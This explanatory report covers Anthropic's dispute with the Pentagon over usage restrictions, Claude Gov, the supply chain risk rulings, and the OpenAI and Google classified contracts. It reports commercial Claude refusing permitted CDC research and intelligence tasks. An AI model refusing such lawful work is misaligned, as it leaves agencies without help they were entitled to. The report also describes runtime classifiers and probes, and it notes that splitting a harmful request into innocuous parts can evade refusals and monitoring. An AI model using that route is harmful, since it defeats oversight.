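Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case before a federal appeals court, describes the original terms as a usage policy with a "government-specific addendum". These terms broadly prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, "among other things". The brief does not name the other things, so it is hard to know which additional bans the Pentagon accepted in 2025 and which still applied in January 2026.

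*DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, includes weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted. The article does not quote the permission. Lin does not mention it, but she gives only examples of permitted uses, so the two accounts are compatible. If RedState is right, an engineer at a Pentagon laboratory could have asked Claude for help with a missile's warhead, which Anthropic forbids ordinary customers to do.

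Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage restrictions had obstructed a military operation. According to Anthropic, the department did not object to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov, and it expanded its use of the models while the restrictions applied. This suggests that the restrictions did little to hinder the Pentagon in 2025. Amodei's statement is weak evidence by itself, though, because Anthropic could not see how the department was using Claude.

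### Can the public exception be reconciled with these terms?

The Pentagon's policy, as Lin described it, allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's help page on its government exceptions is dated two months after that policy, but it keeps the ban on "malicious cyber operations" even for selected agencies.

One way to reconcile the two is to read "malicious" as covering only unauthorized hacking, so that a military unit disabling an enemy network under lawful orders does nothing malicious. But then the ban would hardly restrict government agencies, whose operations usually have some legal authorization. This reading also doesn't explain the permission for intelligence collection, since the page mentions only analysis. It could not explain a permission for weapons development either, because the page bans weapons design without limiting the ban to "malicious" uses.

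The page begins with a general statement that Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. It then gives the example of foreign intelligence, followed directly by the sentence about the remaining bans. A better explanation, given this order, is that those bans may apply only to agencies that received the foreign intelligence exception. The Pentagon would then have had a separate, broader contract under the same general statement.

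The two texts are consistent on that reading, but an allied government that relied on the page would not know it could ask for help with offensive cyber operations.

### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

Written permission to use a model for a task is of little use if the model refuses the task. When Anthropic introduced Claude Gov in June 2025, it expected agencies to use the models for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, strategic planning and operational support, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Anthropic also said the models refuse less when working with classified information.

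In its appeal brief, Anthropic explained that commercial versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material because of their ordinary guardrails. This is sensible for the general public, since a document stamped "secret" that an anonymous user uploads may well have been stolen. Intelligence analysts handle such documents all day, but a commercial model can't reliably tell these users apart. Anthropic could train Claude Gov differently because the government had already vetted the people who would use it.

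Özden (2026) gives a broader explanation in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, arguing that Anthropic created Claude Gov because a department that fights wars would be frustrated by a model that refuses to help it harm anyone. The announcement does not go that far. A model could read every secret document it received and still decline to plan an attack. In practice, though, working with secret military documents often means helping with violence, because many of them are about violence.

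Anthropic's statements do not include refusal rates for either version, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Claude Gov kept some technical safeguards. It very probably retained some of its safety training, since Anthropic uses training to make Claude follow instructions reliably. Anthropic could enforce its usage policy only by contract, but the model's training could still cause it to refuse requests, whether or not the contract allowed them.

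The appeals court in Washington put more weight on training when it ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent some tasks. The court counted this training as a way of "manipulating" the product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Lin's finding and the majority's are compatible as descriptions of the technology, because Anthropic can shape what a model tends to refuse before delivering it but cannot detect or stop a contract violation afterward.

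### Refusals at the CDC and the Pentagon

The best-documented refusals are those the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received from commercial Claude in 2025. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the appeals ruling, mentions an agency, almost certainly the CDC, where Claude would not answer researchers' questions.

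Neither Lin nor Steptoe describes the questions. Public health researchers study dangerous pathogens, so a model that Anthropic had trained to be careful about biological weapons might have mistaken legitimate research for an attempt to make a weapon.

Anthropic took some time to resolve the refusals. It held contract negotiations with the Pentagon by email from December 2025, and in one of those emails it described the problem as "now almost resolved". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or was unhappy with the solution.

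The CDC had a public mission and lawful reasons for its requests, but it used the same kind of model as a private business, and the model refused the requests. So being a government agency was not enough to reduce refusals. An agency needed either a different model or Anthropic's help adapting the one it had. Anthropic gave that help to an agency with no military role.

Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The CDC's difficulties make that claim hard to take literally, although an agency can report a problem and still like the product.

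The Pentagon asserted that Claude had declined certain tasks for the department and for the CDC, according to Courthouse News. PJ Media, a conservative outlet, reports in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) that the refused requests in the appeals record involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

Refusals of this last kind could be dangerous. If two men discuss a bombing by phone, an analyst needs an accurate summary of the call, including the violent parts, and a model that refuses to read it might delay a warning.

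None of these accounts attributes a refusal to Claude Gov. PJ Media refers only to "Claude" and says Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work. Defense agencies could use standard Claude models through Palantir from November 2024, four months before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, so the refusals probably came from the standard models. Claude Gov may have refused other requests that the published accounts leave out.

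*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the appeals court cited. The refusals are therefore poor evidence about the models the Pentagon was using in 2026, but better evidence that the department cannot know in advance every request a model will refuse. Its tests before deployment reduce that uncertainty but can cover only a sample of possible requests. The majority found the worry reasonable and upheld the supply chain risk designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

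### OpenAI and "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. The Intercept obtained contract documents including version P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 agreement. That version required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

This definition was broader than Anthropic's description of Claude Gov, which concerned only classified material. It also left "minimal" undefined. A refusal rate depends heavily on the requests in the test, so a model that refuses two out of 1,000 questions about supplies might still refuse half the requests to choose bombing targets. The Pentagon did not specify in the document which requests it meant.

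OpenAI denies that it agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not contain it.

There are reasons to doubt that the document was a draft. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final documents only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document dated February 6, 2026 and signed by both sides, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the disputed phrase was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was.

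The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and that the Pentagon would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date. Meanwhile, Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, had suggested the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering questions.

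OpenAI's account could still be true, though only the signed text can settle the question. Two parties can exchange several drafts under one version number, so a signed P00003 without the phrase would be consistent with both the February 6 document and the company's denial. A Pentagon spokesperson supported OpenAI more cautiously, saying the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with the company.

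Even the signed text might not show how OpenAI's models behave, since the two sides could have used different wording to agree to fewer refusals. The government redacted the corresponding section of the February 2026 amendment. The disputed document is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, regardless of who rejected it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. That is too strong, because refusals are only one kind of safeguard, and OpenAI says it controls access to its models and monitors their use. But if a model rarely refuses, monitoring and contract terms have to prevent more of the misuse. Google's later agreement for classified work addressed the same problem with adjustable filters.

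### Monitoring on networks that Anthropic cannot see

Anthropic runs the automated checks on commercial Claude, but once a partner has deployed a model for military operations, Anthropic cannot operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A classifier sorts prompts or answers by risk, and a probe checks the model's internal activity for warning signs.

The risk scores that Claude Gov records could still help the Pentagon supervise its own staff. Lin does not say who can read them. A high score would not prove a violation, because a request for help breaking into a foreign network looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or an authorized military unit. A reviewer would have to compare the score with the unit's orders, and Anthropic normally would not have those orders even if it could see the score.

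The Pentagon once argued that Anthropic had too much control over the deployed models, but by the time of the appeals ruling it had dropped the claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes.

Security approvals determined where government staff could use Claude. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, approved it for the highest levels of cloud security for unclassified information. Claude was already available through Palantir's platform for work classified up to secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets companies for classified work, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and some of the company's staff received personal clearances. Anthropic could then support classified projects.

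These approvals cover how information is protected and do not lift any usage restriction. The government granted the Top Secret clearance while Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were in force, and it did not treat the bans as a security risk at the time.

### An illustration: searching intercepted messages for targets

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks Claude to search 10,000 intercepted messages from a foreign army for those that reveal where the army keeps its mobile missile launchers, so that planners can choose targets.

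If the analyst works for a private security company and has a commercial account, the request violates Anthropic's general policy in at least two ways: it involves tracking people's communications without their consent, and its purpose is to help someone attack them. Claude might refuse, as the consumer version of ChatGPT did when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes. If Claude complied, Anthropic's automated checks might flag or interrupt the request, and the security company might lose its account. The analyst could still get an answer by splitting the search into harmless-looking questions, because refusals and monitoring don't stop every harmful request.

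A Pentagon analyst could make the same request to Claude Gov on a classified network. The policy permits foreign intelligence analysis, and the model is less likely to refuse messages marked secret. It might return 40 messages that mention launchers and list three probable locations. The system records a risk score for the prompt, but Anthropic sees neither the score nor the messages.

If the Pentagon analyst had the same written permission but only a commercial model, the result might resemble the CDC's experience. Claude might still refuse a request that the contract allowed.

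It is less certain whether the Pentagon's policy allows planners to use the three locations for a strike. Lin does not include targeting in her examples of permitted activities, and the full policy is not public. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not apply if an officer examined the locations and decided whether to attack, but it would if the Pentagon let armed drones search the three areas and attack any launchers they found without human involvement. The Pentagon would then be breaching its terms, but Anthropic would have no technical way to stop the drones or find out about the attack.

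The ban on mass surveillance would work the same way. If the analyst searched the emails of a million Americans instead of the foreign army's messages, the policy would forbid the search, but Anthropic could not block it. Claude might decline because of its training, but Anthropic has not claimed that Claude Gov can reliably recognize such a request.

Fewer refusals also do not make the answers more accurate. If Claude confuses two places with similar names, one of the three locations may be a village with no launchers, and the planners must catch the mistake before the strike.

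### Contractors and private security firms

Some of these privileges extended to companies working for the government. Anthropic's partners agreed to the Pentagon's usage policy because they ran the platforms the department used to access Claude. Other defense contractors had built Claude into products for the government or used it to create such products. When the Pentagon later demanded permission for all lawful uses, it wanted that permission to cover its contractors and subcontractors too.

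However, a contractor could probably use these permissions only for its government work. The Pentagon-specific policy covered work for the Department of War, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that Palantir could rely on it to hack a bank's competitor on the bank's behalf.

Agencies outside national security gained access too. In August 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to the executive, legislative and judicial branches. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that access was limited to people working in classified environments. Either Anthropic had widened access or the agreement covered a different government version. Courts presumably did not receive permission for offensive cyber operations, because Anthropic adapts its restrictions to each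 customer's mission and legal powers.

Private security firms can also get special access, but of a different kind. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability and given it to selected organizations to secure their software. A company in the program therefore had a more powerful tool for finding security flaws than a government agency outside it.

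Anthropic briefed senior American officials on Mythos before making it available to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying the model that spring, while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain.

Glasswing gave companies a stronger model, Mythos, but for defense. Defense and offense differ partly in intent, since a flaw that a company finds in its own mail server could also let an attacker into someone else's. Using Mythos to attack a rival would still fall outside the program's purpose. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has given any private customer the permission for offensive operations that the Pentagon had in January 2026.

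Events that private customers did not control could also interrupt their access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the effects of a suspension in June 2026, as well as a government order to suspend access for foreign nationals. Gloster, whom it quotes, warned that broad restrictions could slow security repairs because technology companies depend on engineers who are not US citizens. It seems that only states and the companies working for them had permission to attack, though others also had early access to the best cyber models.

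### What the policy changes opened, and what they did not

Without Anthropic's government exception, the Pentagon could still have had Claude summarize published reports or help write logistics software, but the most sensitive uses, such as offensive cyber operations, would have violated Anthropic's general policy.

Agencies needed more than the exception to use the model for classified work. Anthropic also had to train Claude Gov to refuse less, and its partners needed platforms that the government had approved for classified information. Even with the exception, an agency could not lawfully have uploaded its intercepted messages to an ordinary commercial account.

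Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts because partners ran its models on systems it could not access. It could have granted the same permissions for a service it monitored itself. OpenAI says it monitors its own service on the Pentagon's classified networks.

At OpenAI, governments gained an exclusive privilege only in October 2025, when the company began to require its approval for national security work.

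By January 2026, Pentagon staff could use Gemini on GenAI.mil because the department had contracted for it and approved a secure version. Google's withdrawal of its pledge gave customers no new rights.

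## The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" and Anthropic refuses, 2026

Through most of 2025, government agencies needed an exception from Anthropic to use Claude in ways the company's general policy forbade. That fall, the Pentagon began to insist that it be able to use AI models for anything the law allowed, whatever limits the supplier preferred.

The demand arose in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". This account comes from Judge Rita Lin's August order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

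On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general purchasing rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services, and gave them 180 days, until early July. He also told the department to use models without usage limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

An "any lawful use" clause covers even uses that neither side thought of when they signed, unless a law forbids them.

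The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the draft would require AI companies to grant the government an irrevocable license to use their systems for any lawful purpose. This clause could matter more for surveillance than the Pentagon's, because civilian agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security do most of the surveillance inside the United States. It is unclear whether the agency has adopted a final version.

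### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Lin did not list the restrictions that Anthropic gave up. But if only two bans were to remain in the Pentagon's contract, the department could have asked Claude to help design a missile or write false news stories for a foreign audience, as long as the work was lawful.

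Anthropic defended the ban on autonomous warfare mainly on the grounds that Claude could not yet do such work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. That argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's case on surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But the company also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and a more reliable model would not solve that problem.

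In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". These explanations are compatible, but a supplier worried only about reliability could warn the customer and let it decide, whereas one with a moral objection would want the contract to forbid the use.

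The Pentagon held that the law should be the only limit and that no supplier should have a say in military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that on December 4 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin read this as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. But a call might take too long for an officer facing an attack, so the Pentagon's objection to that offer was reasonable.

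Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the two bans.

### Reported uses in Venezuela and Iran

The courts have established little about Claude's role in military operations. Three appeals judges wrote in an April order that the Department of War had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024 (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

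Lin discussed one operation without naming it. An Anthropic executive had made a comment to a supplier of operational support software, and the Pentagon took it as questioning Claude's use in the operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law, morality or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

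The link to Venezuela comes from news reports that identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic put such reports into the appeals court's record, according to RedState. Its decision to file them makes the identification more credible but does not make it a court finding. Summarizing intelligence before the raid and helping to direct it would be very different uses, and Lin's account does not show which, if either, took place.

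The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post reported that American forces also used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began on February 28, including to help identify targets. Lin made no finding about this. If people chose which targets to attack, this use would not have violated Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare.

### The ultimatum and the two designations

On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

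Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found the two threats hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. It would be odd to force a company to supply a model while fearing that the company would sabotage it, though a government can need a product and still object to its supplier's terms.

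Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared a broader ban, writing that no company that did business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban would have made Amazon choose between hosting Claude and selling cloud services to the Pentagon. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave Hegseth the power to issue the ban.

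The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency quickly announced they were dropping Anthropic's products, and on February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to use Claude. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions or doubts.

The formal designations followed on March 3 under Section 3252, a Pentagon procurement law that covers national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies across federal procurement. On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to defense contracts.

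The risk analysis behind the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Department rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. According to Anthropic (2026), it received notice of the FASCSA designation on March 4 but did not get the full determination until March 19.

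Lin temporarily blocked the two orders and the Section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA designation. It had not yet considered whether the designation was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges gave less weight to financial harm to one company than to interference in the Pentagon's choice of AI during an "active military conflict".

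### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to split its case between two courts because FASCSA sends this kind of challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. Lin's court reviewed the rest of the case.

| Subject | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the government |
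| Actions reviewed | President's order, Hegseth's order, Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | "Sabotage", add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage", add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Substantially because of Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
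| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawful, because it had no chance to respond beforehand | Lawful, because it got prompt notice and a chance to contest |

Lin concluded that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in its product. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in negotiations. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by insisting on its terms.

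Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, applied a broader statute. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the FASCSA definition. Katsas disagreed, holding that what a supplier does to its product matters regardless of its reasons, according to The National Law Review. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, even if the company has what Katsas called "noble intentions".

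The text gives Katsas some support, because Congress had used the word "adversary" in the older law and wrote "any person" in FASCSA. That difference shows that a supplier need not be an enemy, but it does not settle whether training a model to refuse a task, and telling the customer so, is the kind of manipulation Congress meant.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She thought Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that the law did not cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation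 a "spectacular overreach", as Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law point to different threats. Such statements can help a court interpret a law, though Frazier accepts that they are not decisive.

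### Different readings of the same evidence

The statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin gave little weight to Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Anthropic had worked to fix, while the majority treated past refusals as evidence that Claude might not do what the government asked.

Lin and the majority also disagreed about the executive's comment on the military operation. Lin considered it a question that led to no action, while the majority considered it a dispute over whether the contract allowed the operation, which left the Pentagon unsure of Claude. Katsas reasoned that because Anthropic was ready to use training to enforce its contract terms, the department had grounds to fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk reports.

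The known refusals mostly involved material that a cautious commercial model might reject, such as classified documents, so they do not show that Anthropic had trained Claude to enforce its ban on autonomous weapons. Still, the Pentagon did not have to wait for a failure in combat to decide that the risk was too high.

The government's account of the risk changed during the lawsuits. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By May the government's "true concern" was that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a model before delivery, according to an Anthropic filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

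Lin saw these changes as a sign that the Pentagon was looking for a justification after the fact. She also noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before use and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such changes. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao were less reassured by testing. Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

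The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust, much of which she traced to the company's public statements.

Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had argued for limits since its founding and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and it acted only after he refused the contract term.

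Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon had not treated the usage restrictions as a security risk in the two years they had existed. The department raised that possibility only after the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael complained that Anthropic had used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The order of events doesn't show whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing the contract term or for criticizing it publicly, because Amodei's statement of February 26 did both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's reading, since it tied the punishment to the contract term, while Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. The government's later claim that Anthropic might secretly change a model regardless of the contract also supports Lin's reading, because accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed that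 fear.

The two courts also judged different government actions. A concern about weapons failing in combat could explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a housing regulator had to stop using it. Lin reviewed the government-wide order and described it as part of an effort to make a public example of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion. Henderson did not decide the free speech question, because she had already concluded that the statute did not authorize the designation.

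### What a company that keeps a ban now risks

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier, and it had others available. OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of other companies' defense work, in addition to ending its own contract, as the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported. A contractor that uses Claude in Army logistics software may have to replace it, even if the software has nothing to do with surveillance or weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

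Lin's ruling bars agencies from carrying out the president's order and voids Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, so a defense contractor can keep using Claude in its work for a bank or a hospital. But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government needed to win only one of the cases to create risks for companies that rely on Anthropic.

The boundaries of defense work are less clear. According to the law firm Wiley's *ICYMI*, the government said the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a national security system. That assurance did not cover the FASCSA designation, the only one still in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* therefore advises defense contractors to keep treating the order as an active requirement.

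The majority's reasoning could apply to many other AI companies, because they commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and this would count as manipulating the product. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin faulted the Pentagon for never explaining which alternatives it had considered under Section 3252, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the secretary's finding under FASCSA.

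A company might try to reduce its risk by keeping a ban in the contract without training the model to enforce it. A disagreement over the contract could still count against the company, as the executive's comment did against Anthropic. Companies that want to keep such bans therefore have a reason not to ask how the military is using their models, although asking may be the only way to discover a violation.

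On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, Foretek (2026) reported on November 10 that a think tank aligned with Trump had urged the court to deny the request, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

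The government could also still appeal Lin's ruling, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that an appeal was expected. The government had earlier appealed her temporary order of March to the Ninth Circuit, which put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

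## What OpenAI and Google agreed to for classified work, 2026

OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, a clause that Anthropic refused. The OpenAI and Google agreements also include wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it differs in form from the bans Anthropic wanted.

Anthropic wanted a contract that banned certain uses outright, even if they were legal. OpenAI's February 27 agreement defined most of its limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. According to press reports, Google's agreement says its AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" certain purposes, a statement of intent that may not be legally binding.

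### OpenAI's agreement of February 27

According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), OpenAI began negotiating with the Pentagon on a Wednesday and signed a contract that Friday. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

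The second half of that sentence removes much of the restriction in the first. Because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, the clause may forbid very little. OpenAI describes its "red line" more broadly than the published wording, as no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. Its spokesperson told Biddle in September that the signed agreement reflects this broader limit.

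For intelligence work, the February text required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Pentagon directives and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A lawyer could argue that a supervisor's approval is a constraint, so monitoring with that approval is allowed.

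The president can rewrite executive orders, and the Pentagon its own directives. OpenAI says such changes would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". In June, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update one of those rules, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

The published text gives OpenAI's claim only partial support. It cites the directive by date (January 25, 2023) in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The years attached to the statutes are part of their names, and Congress has amended one of them, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), many times. Thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions on the question rejected OpenAI's reading. Tillipman is more cautious and says the public cannot assess how the freeze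 works without the full agreement. An unpublished clause could still prove OpenAI right.

### The amendment on domestic surveillance

The agreement was unpopular with OpenAI's customers and some of its staff. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a boycott of ChatGPT helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went back to Under Secretary Emil Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. On March 2 Altman announced new language, which neither side had formally signed yet, and admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

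The first of its two sentences provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information.

OpenAI's February text covered only "private information". Axios points out that this left open the use of location records, browsing histories and financial data sold by brokers. The amendment expressly names purchased data. In one respect it is stricter than Anthropic's ban, which concerned *mass* surveillance. Deliberately tracking a single American would violate OpenAI's new text but might not violate Anthropic's.

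OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Serving them would require a new agreement. This excludes some of the organizations most likely to search large collections of communications. Intelligence work can still continue under the contract, which has a paragraph on "intelligence activities", and military commands have their own intelligence staffs. The two sentences that OpenAI published do not include the exclusion, so it is unclear whether it is a contract term or an assurance.

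### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

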